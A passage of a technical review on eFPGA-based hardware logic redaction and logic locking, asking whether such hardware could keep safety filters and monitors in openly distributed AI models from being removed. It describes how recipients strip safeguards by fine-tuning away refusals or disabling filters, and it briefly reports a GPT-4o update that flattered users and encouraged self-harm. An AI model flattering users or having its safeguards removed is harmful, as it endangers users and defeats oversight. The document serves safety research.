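# Hardware logic redaction and the protection of safety components in openly distributed AI models

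## Open models, removable safeguards and reconfigurable chips

Hardware logic redaction keeps part of a chip's design secret from the factory that makes the chip. The designer replaces a piece of the circuit with a block of reconfigurable logic, an embedded field-programmable gate array (eFPGA). The block does nothing useful until someone loads the right configuration file, which the designer withholds during manufacture.

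Hardware logic redaction was developed in response to design theft, but it might also help with a problem in AI safety. When developers publish a model openly, anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. If a chip designer can deliver a circuit with a part that the factory cannot read, perhaps a model developer could deliver a safety component that the user can neither read nor remove.

### Open-weight models and where their safeguards sit

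An AI model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. An open-weight model need not be open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data. Here, "recipient" means anyone who holds a copy of a distributed model or chip and controls the machine it runs on.

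Developers have good reasons to publish weights. Recipients can run the model on their own computers without sending sensitive data to a third party, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and study it in ways that a paid interface does not allow. However, developers cannot recall the weights once others have copied them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

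A developer can put a safeguard in the weights, in a separate filter model, or in the software around the model.

Safeguards in the weights come from training. Developers fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on new data, so that it refuses certain requests. Typically people rate the model's answers, and the training favours the kind they rate well. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same numbers as the model's knowledge, not in a separate file or module, and a recipient who can fine-tune the model again can train that tendency away. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes erodes refusals by accident. Researchers use "tamper resistance" for the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the model. One way to raise it is to keep dangerous material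 out of the training data, since a recipient cannot restore what the model never learned.

A safety filter inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Often it is a second model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can route every conversation through the filter, and users cannot bypass it. In an open-weight release, the filter is a separate component, and the main model can answer without it. Casper and colleagues call such external tools "trivial" for the recipient to disable. According to Tse and colleagues, they still prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users, and give companies a starting point for building their own safety systems. All of these benefits depend on the recipient having little desire to remove the filter.

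The surrounding software includes monitors that record or report a model's behaviour without necessarily blocking it, limits on what the model can do on a computer or the internet, and points at which a person must approve an action. A provider that hosts its own model can combine these safeguards with account rules and cut off customers who break them. Once someone else has the weights, they choose what software to run with them. Bengio and colleagues list removing protective code, along with fine-tuning, as a route to misuse. The developer does not learn that the code has been removed.

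Many recipients have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and fine-tuning the largest models takes serious computing power. But a single capable recipient can publish a copy without the safeguards for everyone else, so the average recipient's skill matters less than it might seem. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, and a practical defence can only make the job onerous. Chip-security researchers also judge most of their defences by how much effort an attack takes, which is part of why the two fields can be compared.

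### How a chip reaches its user

Many companies that design chips own no factory. In *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security*, Pearce, Karri and Tan (2023) describe a supply chain in which vendors supply ready-made circuit blocks, an integrator assembles them into one design, a foundry manufactures the chip, and a separate facility tests it before it reaches the end user. Here, "design house" means the party that owns the design and wants to protect it.

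The foundry needs the complete geometric layout to manufacture the chip. A dishonest foundry can use that layout to reconstruct the netlist, the list of the circuit's gates and the wires between them. It could then make and sell extra chips, copy the design for a competitor, or insert a malicious circuit.

Logic locking was an early answer, dating from 2008. The design house adds gates to the circuit so that it works correctly only with a secret key. For example, it can cut a wire and insert an XOR gate that takes the wire's signal and one bit of the key as inputs. The gate passes the signal unchanged if the key bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. Someone reading the netlist sees the gate but does not know which behaviour the real design uses. A key of N bits gives 2^N possible versions of the circuit. The design house loads the right key into protected memory only after the chips come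 back from the foundry.

Redaction goes further by borrowing from the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic its owner sets after manufacture. Its basic element is the lookup table (LUT), a small memory that stores the output for every combination of inputs. A table with two inputs stores four bits, one for each combination. If those bits are 0, 0, 0, 1, the table behaves as an AND gate, and if they are 0, 1, 1, 0, it behaves as an XOR gate. In general, a table with K inputs stores 2^K bits and can act as any of 2^(2^K) functions, or 65,536 for four inputs. An FPGA contains many such tables, along with storage elements and configurable wiring that connects them. A configuration file called the bitstream fills the tables and sets the wiring.

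An eFPGA is a block of this kind embedded in a larger chip whose other circuits are fixed. The unprogrammed block, with its empty tables and unset wiring, is called the fabric. In redaction, the design house replaces the logic it most wants to hide with a fabric and keeps the bitstream to itself. In *Reconfigurable Logic for Hardware IP Protection*, Collini, Tan and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of logic locking. The foundry can still see most of the gates in a locked circuit, though it can't be sure about some of them, whereas in place of redacted logic it sees only a blank fabric that could perform a vast number of functions. Fabrics are larger and slower than fixed gates, so designers redact only selected parts.

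Redaction hides what a block does, but not where it is. A fabric is a regular grid, and *Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* (2021) counts this regularity as a strength, because a generic structure reveals little about the logic it will carry. But the grid also looks different from the rest of the chip, so Bhandari, Moosa and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring eFPGA-based Redaction for IP Protection*, assume that an attacker can identify and isolate it. This matters less to a design house that only wants to keep its circuit secret than to a developer worried that someone will remove the block.

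Attacks on protected circuits have different goals. In some, the attacker tries to recover the key or the bitstream. In function recovery, the attacker reproduces what the hidden logic does, exactly or approximately, without necessarily finding its key or bitstream. In a removal attack, the attacker doesn't need the secret and instead finds the protective part of the circuit and takes it out.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

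Another kind of hardware, the trusted execution environment (TEE), already addresses the case in which a machine's owner may be the attacker. A TEE is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the owner is not meant to read or change. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors. According to *OML* (2024), a paper on how a developer might distribute a model and keep control over its use, even an administrator with full rights over the machine cannot inspect a program running in a TEE.

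A remote developer cannot see what software the recipient has loaded, so isolation alone is not enough. Attestation provides that information through a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running. A developer can distribute an encrypted model and release the decryption key only to a TEE that attests to the expected program. That program can then enforce conditions, such as the query cap that *OML* gives as an example.

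Running the whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the safeguard, but it makes the model much less open because the recipient can no longer read or alter the weights. It is also slower and uses more energy. Engineers therefore sometimes put only the sensitive part of a computation inside the TEE and run the rest on faster hardware. Redaction involves a similar trade-off, since it protects a small part of a design well and leaves the rest visible.

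### Who is distrusted

Redaction began as a defence against the foundry. In the scheme that Bhandari and colleagues describe, a possibly dishonest foundry makes the chip without receiving the bitstream, and legitimate end users load the bitstream afterwards. Because the designer trusts these users, it matters less whether they can read the bitstream, and in some versions of the scheme they are expected to have it.

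That picture is most accurate for chips made in small numbers for known customers. An attacker can buy any chip that is on general sale. Researchers call a working, unlocked chip that an attacker can query an "oracle". Collini and colleagues consider access to a working chip plausible for every mass-produced design, and Pearce and colleagues include illegitimate or compromised end users among the usual adversaries. The literature therefore does consider hostile users, though with limited abilities. Bhandari and colleagues make the generous assumption that their attacker can choose inputs and read the chip's internal registers. But they exclude physical attacks, such as reading the chip with optical probes, and assume that the attacker cannot simply extract the bitstream.

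The recipient of an open-weight model is in a much stronger position than either of these attackers.

| Party | Holds | Lacks | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry making a redacted chip | The layout, and hence the netlist with a blank fabric | The bitstream and a working chip | The hidden function, to copy or alter the design |
| Attacker who has also bought a working chip | The netlist, and the correct output for any chosen input | The bitstream | The hidden function |
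| Recipient of an open-weight model | The weights, any filter shipped with them, and control of the machine | Nothing | The model's answers without the safeguard |

Every recipient of an open model starts with a working copy, so the favourable case for redaction, in which the attacker has only a netlist, never arises. The recipient also has unlimited time and no supervision. To use redaction, a developer would have to withhold something from the recipient by placing it in hardware that the recipient possesses but cannot read, which is a harder condition than the one redaction was designed to meet.

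The last column of the table matters at least as much. A thief of chip designs needs to know what the hidden block does, because a redacted chip fails if the fabric stays blank. Someone who wants an unrestricted language model only needs to remove the safety filter, not understand it. The model still works without the filter, and it also answers requests the filter would have blocked.

### The question, and the evidence that bears on it

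To keep a safety filter or monitor in force inside a model whose recipient can retrain it or cut parts out, redaction would have to meet two conditions. The recipient must be unable to work out the hidden logic well enough to replace it with a harmless imitation, and the model must be of little use without that logic. Redaction research mostly addresses the first condition, secrecy. The second, dependence, takes little extra work in chips because a design house naturally redacts circuits that the chip needs.

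As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put a safety filter or a monitor of model behaviour behind redacted logic and tested whether a recipient can defeat it. The nearest work is *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*, in which Das, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose adding an eFPGA to a specialised chip that runs language models outside the data centre. They would use the eFPGA to redact critical logic, such as the units that handle compressed number formats, and to host runtime monitors. Although the vocabulary is very close to that of AI safety, these monitors check voltage, timing and the integrity of stored data to catch attacks on the hardware, not whether an answer is dangerous. Das and colleagues also list "security policy logic" among the logic that reverse engineers might target and recommend redacting it, but they do not develop the idea. Their evaluation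 consists of ratings of low, medium and high. They argue that the parts could fit on one chip, but leave open whether a determined owner could get past them.

Less direct evidence comes from both fields. Attacks on redacted circuits show how long a secret bitstream, or the function it implements, stays secret once an attacker can query a working chip, as a recipient always could. Theoretical work on hiding circuits bears on whether any design could do better. Removal attacks on locked circuits come closest to what a recipient would attempt with a filter, although they remove a lock rather than a safety component.

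A few groups have hidden part of a neural network, or of the chip that runs it, so that the network performs badly without the secret. *REDACTOR* (2025), for example, applies eFPGA redaction to a neural-network accelerator and selects modules where a wrong bitstream will damage the model's accuracy. This is evidence that a model can be made to depend on a hidden component, as it does not depend on a safety filter. But the redaction is meant to stop design theft, and the accelerator works normally for customers with the right bitstream, whatever they use it for.

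Researchers have measured how well the safeguards in open models survive deliberate tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested models trained on filtered data. These tests involve no special hardware, but they show what a hardware-protected filter would have to improve on, and what a recipient could still do to the weights if only the filter were protected. Proposals to enforce safeguards through hardware range from research papers to forum posts such as *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, and most have not been tested experimentally. A November 2026 survey by Tse and colleagues classes cryptographic and hardware-based methods as "nascent" and notes that nobody has yet demonstrated them on a frontier model.

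## Design studies: how eFPGA redaction works and what it costs

Most published work on redaction consists of design studies, in which a team moves part of an open-source circuit into an eFPGA fabric and measures how much larger and slower the chip becomes and how much more power it uses. These overheads limit how much of a design it is practical to hide, and therefore what sort of safety component redaction could protect.

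### From a finished design to a working chip

Chip designers write their circuits as text in a hardware description language and divide them into modules, each with its own inputs and outputs. In the flow that Bhandari and colleagues used, the designer finishes the whole design and then picks a module to hide. OpenFPGA, an open-source program that generates fabrics, finds the smallest fabric that can hold the module. The designer simulates this fabric with the module loaded to check its outputs, then lays it out as a self-contained block. The block takes the module's place in the design, and ordinary layout software arranges the complete chip. The foundry receives the resulting file.

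A separate branch of the flow turns the hidden module into a bitstream. One program rewrites the module as a network of lookup tables. Another assigns each table to a position in the fabric and routes every connection through the configurable wiring. These steps determine the value of every configuration bit, and the design house keeps the resulting file secret.

When the chips come back, the design house or a trusted customer loads the bitstream. In the fabrics that *Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* examines, the configuration bits sit in one long chain of storage cells, and a dedicated clock loads one bit per cycle. After that, secrecy depends on how the finished product stores and loads the bitstream. *EvoLUTe* (Guo, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) assumes that it is kept in tamper-proof memory. *NuRedact* (Das, Azar and Kamali, 2026) assumes that attackers never see it unencrypted and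 cannot reach the circuit that loads it. Neither study tests these assumptions, and someone who owned a chip that enforced an unwelcome safety filter would have good reason to try to defeat these protections.

### Logic bits and wiring bits

A half adder, which adds two one-bit numbers A and B, is small enough to redact by hand. Its sum output is A XOR B, and its carry output is A AND B. Each output needs one two-input lookup table, holding 0, 1, 1, 0 for the sum and 0, 0, 0, 1 for the carry. If the wires were fixed, only these eight bits would be secret. Each table could hold any of 16 functions, so an attacker would face 16 × 16 = 256 possibilities.

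The wiring in a fabric is also configurable. Suppose each of the four table inputs can take its signal from A, from B, or from the output of either table. Each input then needs a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of several signals. Choosing among four signals takes two bits, so the wiring adds 4 × 2 = 8 bits. Fabrics usually also put a flip-flop, which stores one bit until the next clock tick, behind each table, with one more bit per table to set whether the output passes through it. The half adder now needs 18 bits, which allow 262,144 settings.

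Many of those settings describe the same circuit. For example, swapping A and B at the inputs of both tables changes four multiplexer settings but leaves the sum and carry unchanged. Other settings feed a table's output back into its own input. Real fabrics also allow such loops, which complicate some attacks.

The proportions are similar in a real fabric. The smallest one that Bhandari and colleagues built, a 3×3 grid, has a 563-bit bitstream, of which 336 bits set the wiring between logic blocks, 215 configure the blocks themselves, and 12 set each pin as an input or an output. The fabric is just large enough for a circuit that adds two 2-bit numbers. That adder occupies about 12 square micrometres in fixed gates, while the fabric that replaces it occupies 6,207, roughly 500 times as much.

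### What a fabric costs

A fabric is a grid of tiles. Most tiles contain a logic block, which is a cluster of lookup tables with their flip-flops and some internal wiring. Designers can change the grid size, the number of inputs per table (K) and the number of tables per block (N). A block also needs enough inputs to feed its tables, commonly set at K(N+1)/2. *Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* covers every combination of K from 3 to 7 and N from 2 to 8 on three grid sizes, for a total of 105 fabrics, all laid out with a 45-nanometre cell library.

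| Grid | K | N | Bitstream (bits) | Area (mm²) | Delay (ns) | Power (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 3 | 2 | 642 | 0.006 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| 4×4 | 7 | 8 | 6,361 | 0.068 | 1.83 | 8.17 |
| 5×5 | 5 | 7 | 5,379 | 0.059 | 3.99 | 8.69 |
| 6×6 | 3 | 2 | 2,090 | 0.020 | 6.47 | 2.62 |
| 6×6 | 3 | 8 | 5,647 | 0.067 | 8.74 | 9.73 |
| 6×6 | 7 | 8 | 25,305 | 0.224 | 3.33 | 30.43 |

The largest fabric has about forty times the bitstream length, area and power of the smallest. Delay, the time a signal needs to cross the slowest path, does not scale the same way. Three of the fabrics in the table have bitstreams of 5,000 to 6,500 bits and similar area and power, but their delays range from 1.83 to 8.74 nanoseconds. Wider lookup tables reduce delay because more of a computation stays inside one block, so signals make fewer trips through the switches between blocks. A longer bitstream also does not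 reliably make a fabric harder to attack.

Even the largest of these bitstreams is about three kilobytes. A neural network with one million 8-bit weights, tiny by current standards, has one megabyte of weights. A safety filter that is itself a trained model would not fit into any fabric in the study, so redaction at this scale could at most hide a small piece of logic that the filter or the main model needs. The tools can handle larger fabrics, since OpenFPGA's developers have taken one with 160,000 lookup tables to a finished layout in about 24 hours, but the obstacle is the extra area and power required and the loss of speed.

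### What redaction costs a whole chip

The relative overhead of redaction depends on how much else is on the chip. Bhandari and colleagues added fabrics of increasing size to PicoSoC, a small open-source system built around a RISC-V processor. A 3×3 fabric increased PicoSoC's area by 7%, its power by 34% and its delay by 46%. A 6×6 fabric more than doubled the area and power and raised the delay from 1.28 to 4.71 nanoseconds, which would cut the clock speed to less than a third. A much smaller circuit, which computes greatest common divisors, occupies 403 square micrometres. Hiding one comparator in that circuit took a 5×5 fabric and made the design 170 times larger.

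*Hardware Redaction via Designer-Directed Fine-Grained eFPGA Insertion* (Mohan, Atli and colleagues, 2021) reports more moderate figures on an industrial 22-nanometre process. Hiding the control path of a RISC-V processor increased the design's area to 1.89 times the original and its delay to 2.36 times. For a GPS code generator, the area rose to 1.39 times the original and the delay hardly changed. Mohan and colleagues used "soft" fabrics, which are built from the same standard cells as the rest of the chip, so a designer can make one as small as the hidden logic allows. Commercial fabrics tend to be much bigger. One product line that *Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* cites starts at about a thousand lookup tables.

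A fabric of a fixed size would take up a negligible share of the area of a large chip, such as one that runs AI models, but the delay does not shrink in the same way. A chip's slowest path limits its speed, and Bhandari and colleagues found that a module with time to spare in fixed gates can become the slowest part of the chip once it moves into a fabric. They could not predict this, and each attempt was slow. A full run for PicoSoC and a 6×6 fabric took about eight hours.

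DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the US Air Force Research Laboratory funded several of the researchers behind both fabric studies, and the Office of Naval Research also contributed. The funding was for developing and testing the method, and is not evidence that redacted chips are in military service.

### Choosing what to hide

Because embedded FPGA fabric takes up a lot of chip area, designers have to choose which parts of a circuit to hide in it. One approach is to hide whatever is most valuable to a thief. *Functional Obfuscation of Hardware Accelerators through Selective Partial Design Extraction* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2019) starts from a behavioural description, a program that specifies what a circuit should compute before anyone has worked out its gates. It moves selected operations onto an embedded FPGA, adding more to increase a security score until the area reaches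 a limit. Mohan and colleagues let the designer name the modules that seem critical. A third method compares two designs that do similar jobs and hides the differences, on the theory that they give a product its edge. *ALICE* (Muscari Tomajoli, Collini and colleagues, 2022) points out that a designer often has no second version to compare.

ALICE automates the choice of which modules to redact. The designer names the outputs to protect and limits the number of fabrics and the pins on each. The program traces how data flows through the design and gives each module a point for every chosen output it affects. It discards low-scoring modules and those with too many pins, and groups the remaining modules into clusters that could share a fabric. It then generates a fabric for each cluster and looks for the best combination.

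The final ranking depends on how full each fabric is. Muscari Tomajoli and colleagues want well-filled fabrics, partly because an unused output gives itself away by staying at zero and partly because a half-empty fabric leaves an attacker less logic to recover. They define the score of a fabric as

α × (P_max − P) / P_max + β × (L_max − L) / L_max

where P is the share of its pins in use, L is the share of its logic blocks in use, P_max and L_max are the highest values among all candidates, and α and β are weights that the designer sets. Oddly, this formula gives the highest score to the emptiest fabric, although the text says that the highest score wins. One of the two is probably a slip.

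Muscari Tomajoli and colleagues tried the flow on seven designs. For a DES encryption circuit, when limited to two fabrics of up to 64 pins each, it found 2,105 possible solutions and chose two 8×8 fabrics that hide four modules. When limited to one fabric of up to 96 pins, it chose a 14×14 fabric that hides eight modules. Each search took less than 25 minutes. One signal-processing circuit had no solution at the 64-pin limit because its smallest module has 66 pins.

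ALICE's first step also serves to make the chip useless without the bitstream. A foundry that overproduces a redacted chip has nothing to sell if the chip does not work. Bhandari and colleagues chose several of their targets for this reason. In PicoSoC they hid the logic that signals when memory is ready, which the processor needs for every read and write. In an encryption circuit they hid the signal that marks a result as complete and constants that the cipher needs in each round. In a small test, attack time depended on the fabric and not on the circuit inside it, so they concluded that designers can choose what to hide on other grounds, such as how wrong the outputs are without it.

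ALICE, however, scores influence rather than necessity. A safety filter that can block any answer influences every output, so it would score well even though the model works without it. The processor in PicoSoC, by contrast, can't work without the memory signal's actual value at the right moment.

*SheLL* (Kamali, Azar and colleagues, 2023) proposes hiding mainly the connections between parts of a chip, such as the crossbar that carries data between processor cores and memory. Because a crossbar is a standard component, an attacker who recognises its position could replace the whole fabric with an ordinary one. To prevent this, *SheLL* also moves a small amount of logic from the neighbouring cores into the fabric, so that a standard crossbar no longer works as a replacement. The same reasoning applies to a safety filter, where a plain wire is the obvious replacement and is even simpler than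 a crossbar.

### Making redaction cheaper

Much of the overhead comes from parts of the fabric that the hidden logic never uses, often because the grid must be large enough to fit the design's pins. In the study by Bhandari and colleagues, a 12-bit adder needed a 7×7 grid to fit its 24 inputs and 13 outputs, although it used only 19% of the logic. Requiring the grid to be square adds to the waste. Kamali and colleagues give the example of a design that needs 38 tiles. A 6×6 grid has only 36, so the generator uses a 7×7 grid and leaves 11 of the 49 tiles empty.

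Kamali and colleagues reduced this waste in two ways. First, they built the hidden connections from chains of multiplexers instead of lookup tables. For an eight-channel crossbar, OpenFPGA used 1,650 multiplexers and 650 flip-flops, while their version used 248 multiplexers of different sizes, 12 flip-flops and 431 latches, a simpler kind of storage cell. Second, they physically removed the parts of the fabric that the finished bitstream did not use. Across five designs, they report overheads 53% to 67% lower than three alternative approaches, with PicoSoC at 1.39 times its original area. The savings depended on hiding logic directly next to the hidden connections. When they chose logic one step away, PicoSoC grew to 2.64 times its original area.

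Das and colleagues gave up the regular grid altogether in *NuRedact*. Their program first runs the standard flow, finds which tiles the hidden module uses, and generates a second fabric without the rest. In the more aggressive mode, it also packs the remaining tiles together and puts more pins on each edge tile. The largest saving was for an arbiter, a module in a RISC-V system that decides which part of the chip may use a shared resource. The standard flow had given it 36 tiles, of which it used five, and removing the others cut the area by 83%. The area of the other modules fell by between 10% and 54%, and fell least for those that already fitted in a single tile.

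The headline result of *NuRedact*, a ninefold reduction in area, also comes from the arbiter, but the areas listed in the paper show only a 6.3-fold reduction, from 2,026,867 square micrometres for the uniform fabric to 321,403 for the smallest irregular one. The higher figure appears to come from multiplying two percentage savings that have different baselines. Even the 6.3-fold reduction mostly reflects how badly the square grid suited this one module. An irregular shape also loses some of the protection that earlier work had attributed to uniformity, because a fabric cut to fit one module reveals something about that module's size. Das and colleagues argue that the denser fabric more than makes up for this.

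Guo and colleagues went further and did without the eFPGA fabric. They note that configurable wiring takes up 75% of the area of a typical logic block. Their program, EvoLUTe, splits a circuit into small pieces and replaces some of them with single lookup tables, leaving the wires between them fixed. A piece with four inputs and one output becomes a table with 16 secret bits, however many gates it had. If it had many, the table may even be smaller than the gates it replaces.

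To compare the two approaches, Guo and colleagues kept adding tables until a standard attack failed to finish within 24 hours, then hid an equal amount of logic in an eFPGA. For a circuit that computes sines, 90 tables with about 1,100 secret bits added 20% to the area, while the eFPGA needed 9,000 bits and added 354%. A squaring circuit became 18% smaller with tables and three times as large with an eFPGA. However, the test used only one type of attack and does not measure a weakness of the tables, which is that the connections between them remain visible. Das and colleagues warn that careless placement can reveal the structure of the hidden logic.

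The remaining option is to keep a regular fabric but fit its parameters to the hidden logic. ALICE used four tables of four inputs in every block. Its successor, *ARIANNA* (Collini, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), searches for better values of K and N for each cluster of modules. It starts with the largest tables and blocks the designer allows, because these need the fewest tiles. It then reduces one parameter as far as it can without enlarging the grid, and does the same with the other. For the DES circuit, this took about an hour and a half, compared with almost nine hours to try every combination.

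The largest gain was for a module that stores the constants of the SHA-256 hash function. ALICE had placed it in an 11×11 grid with 13% of the pins in use. ARIANNA fitted it into a 4×4 grid with 59% in use, and the overhead fell by a factor of 3.3. Results for other designs were mixed. For a USB circuit, one variant of the search halved the timing overhead but increased the area by about 15%. In two other designs, the overhead rose 1.2-fold because the program selected larger modules to hide. These factors are hard to compare with the reductions in *SheLL* because the two studies share only one test design.

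Before the search, Collini and colleagues screened the candidate fabrics by attacking each for up to 48 hours. Every 4×4 fabric failed and every 6×6 fabric passed. The 3.3-fold saving therefore comes from a fabric of a size that failed the screening. Collini and colleagues suggest that a designer could still use such a fabric with a separate circuit that stops attackers from reading the chip's internal registers, but the saving does not account for that circuit.

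## Theory: what hiding a circuit can guarantee

Collini and colleagues screened their fabrics by attacking them for 48 hours, which shows only that those attacks failed. Many logic locking schemes have resisted every known attack until someone devised a new one. In 2015, a new method called the SAT attack recovered the keys of all the main schemes published by then. In 2017, the designers of SFLL-HD claimed it was provably secure because it resisted three prominent attacks, but a fourth broke it two years later. Cryptographers have since tried to prove guarantees that cover every attack of a stated kind.

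### What inputs and outputs already reveal

No hiding scheme can stop someone with a working chip from recording its outputs, because a chip has to give the right outputs to be useful.

A hidden block with two inputs and one output has four possible input combinations, so four queries reveal its full behavior, however well the design house has hidden the gates. Three queries may not be enough. If the inputs 00, 01 and 10 all give 0, the block could be an AND gate or a circuit that always outputs 0, and only the input 11 distinguishes them.

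With n binary inputs there are 2^n input combinations and 2^(2^n) possible functions with a one-bit output. Each new query rules out half of the remaining functions, so q queries leave 2^(2^n − q) of them. An attacker who knows nothing else about the function therefore needs all 2^n queries to identify it. At a billion queries a second, that takes about 18 minutes for 40 inputs and 38 million years for 80.

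But practical circuits are far from arbitrary. A circuit with 40 inputs and 100 two-input gates can be wired in fewer than 2^1,900 ways, whereas there are 2^(1.1 trillion) functions of 40 inputs. If every query halved the candidates, 1,900 queries would identify the circuit. The attacker no longer has to try every input. However, real queries often rule out fewer than half the candidates, and working out which ones remain can take enormous computing power.

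*Hardening Circuit-Design IP Against Reverse-Engineering Attacks* (Chhotaray and Shrimpton, 2022) points out that no scheme can hide a function that an attacker can learn from a modest number of queries. It calls such functions "simple". Efficient learning methods are known for some of them, such as functions with a small decision tree, where checking a few input bits in turn is enough to determine the output. Circuits with few inputs are also simple, because an attacker can try every input. Of the 441 locked circuits in a widely used test collection, 84 have ten inputs or fewer, so at most 1,024 queries are enough to learn what each one computes.

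Other functions can be very hard to recover exactly but trivial to approximate. A password check on n-bit inputs outputs 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. Finding that input may take almost 2^n queries, but a circuit that always outputs 0 is wrong only on that input. A safety filter that rarely blocks anything has a similar weakness, since a replacement that allows everything matches it on every harmless request.

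### Recovering the key and recovering the function

Most early work on logic locking treated a scheme as secure if attackers could not find its key. Chhotaray and Shrimpton argue that the design house really wants to protect the circuit's function, and they define the two goals separately.

Both definitions are games that begin with a function F chosen at random from the set the attacker considers possible. The scheme produces a locked circuit and a key for F. The attacker receives the complete locked circuit and may query a working chip. The attacker wins the key-recovery game by producing any key that makes the locked circuit compute F, even if it differs from the original key. To win the function-recovery game, the attacker must produce a circuit that matches F on every input.

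An attacker who has the key can always recover the circuit's function by loading the key into a copy of the locked circuit, but an attacker may also be able to recover the function without the key. For example, a scheme could pick a random 128-bit key but hand the foundry an encoding of the original circuit. The foundry could not guess the key, but it would already have the function. SARLock and Anti-SAT came close to this. They slowed down the SAT attack by making the key take far more queries to find, but a circuit loaded with a wrong key differed from the original on only one or two inputs.

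Chhotaray and Shrimpton then give a scheme, OneChaff, that they prove secure against function recovery. The design house copies F and flips its output on Δ randomly chosen inputs. The foundry builds this decoy together with a blank lookup table. When the chips come back, the design house loads the table with those Δ inputs and their correct outputs, which override the decoy's. For a circuit with 64 input bits and Δ = 1,024, the key has 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 bits.

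The proof limits the attacker's chance of success. If F has n inputs and outputs 1 on h of them, an attacker who makes q queries succeeds with probability at most

(Δ² / (2^n × (h − q)))^(Δ/4) + ε

where ε is the share of the possible functions that are simple enough to learn exactly from q queries in the time available. For an attacker with no working chip, the exponent improves to Δ/2. Chhotaray and Shrimpton consider that case realistic for military devices and other chips that are hard to obtain.

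With 64 inputs, Δ = 1,024 and an F that outputs 1 on a quarter of its inputs, the first term is about 2^(−27,000), which is effectively zero. The guarantee therefore depends on ε, which nobody knows how to calculate. Chhotaray and Shrimpton conjecture that ε is small for functions without much structure, but practical circuits are usually highly structured.

The theorem also requires q to be below both h/8 and Δ²/(256n). In the example, the second limit is 64 queries, which a chip's owner could make in a fraction of a second. Allowing a million queries would require a Δ of about 128,000 and a key of about a megabyte. The theorem gives no guarantee beyond the limit, but this does not mean an attack exists.

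Another weakness is that an attack counts as successful only if it recovers F exactly. The decoy in the example is wrong on only one input in 18 quadrillion, so the foundry starts with an almost perfect copy. Shrimpton acknowledges this weakness in *Reverse Engineer THIS! Towards Provable Cryptographic Protection for Circuit IP*, a post for the research company Galois, where he asks whether a designer would be content if an attacker recovered an 80-input circuit that was correct for all but one combination of inputs. He also warns that a foundry might find the logic that flips the outputs and remove it. The proof covers only circuits with one output bit and no memory, and Shrimpton says the problem is "not even close" to solved.

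### Hiding everything except the size

*Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking* (Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard, under which an attacker should learn nothing about the circuit beyond what the scheme is explicitly meant to reveal, such as its size. The paper also shows that such definitions are easy to get wrong. No scheme can satisfy a 2017 definition by Yasin and colleagues, because an attacker who always answers with the same fixed circuit wins whenever that circuit is the hidden one. A 2020 definition by Di Crescenzo and colleagues counts a scheme as secure even if it gives the attacker the original circuit unchanged.

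Function recovery avoids both mistakes but does not suit redaction, which hides one block inside a visible design. A scheme could lock half of a block and leave the other half readable. It would pass because the attacker cannot reconstruct the whole block. But if the rest of the chip uses only the readable half, the attacker already knows everything the block does for the chip.

Beerel and colleagues propose two definitions that rule this out. In the first, indistinguishability, the attacker chooses two circuits of the same size. The scheme locks one of them at random, and the attacker has to guess which one from the locked version. The scheme is secure if the attacker guesses correctly only slightly more than half the time. The attacker doesn't get a working chip, because one query on an input where the two circuits differ would reveal which was locked.

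The second definition, simulation security, does allow queries. It compares the attacker with a simulator that can query the chip and knows the circuit's size but never sees the locked design. A scheme is secure if the simulator can learn practically everything that the attacker can. The definition does not limit what the queries reveal. Even if a scheme hides a two-input block perfectly, an attacker can work out the block's function by querying all four input combinations. The scheme still counts as secure because the simulator could make the same four queries. Beerel and colleagues prove that any scheme with indistinguishability also has simulation security.

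### Universal circuits

A universal circuit can act as any circuit up to a given size, depending on how its program bits are set. A single lookup table is a small example. Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 how to build larger ones from programmable gates joined by programmable switches. A universal circuit for circuits of up to n gates needs a number of gates proportional to n log n.

The design house locks a circuit this way by sending the foundry a universal circuit of the right size and keeping the program bits as the key. Beerel and colleagues prove the scheme secure by showing that two circuits of the same size lead to the same locked design. An attacker guessing which of the two was locked is therefore right half the time, even with unlimited computing power.

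The drawback is the length of the key. There are at least n^n circuits with n gates, and a key that can select any of them needs at least n log₂ n bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 21 million bits, or 2.6 megabytes. Beerel and colleagues prove that any scheme with a meaningfully shorter key can meet the indistinguishability definition only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. Beerel and colleagues doubt that any of the locking schemes they surveyed meets the definition, because none relies on such an assumption.

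*Logic Locking*, by Masserova, Garg and colleagues, describes a way to shorten the key by accepting the assumption. The design house encrypts the program bits with a standard cipher such as AES and builds the encrypted bits into the chip along with a circuit to decrypt them. Only the cipher's short key then has to stay secret.

### Why an ordinary eFPGA is not covered

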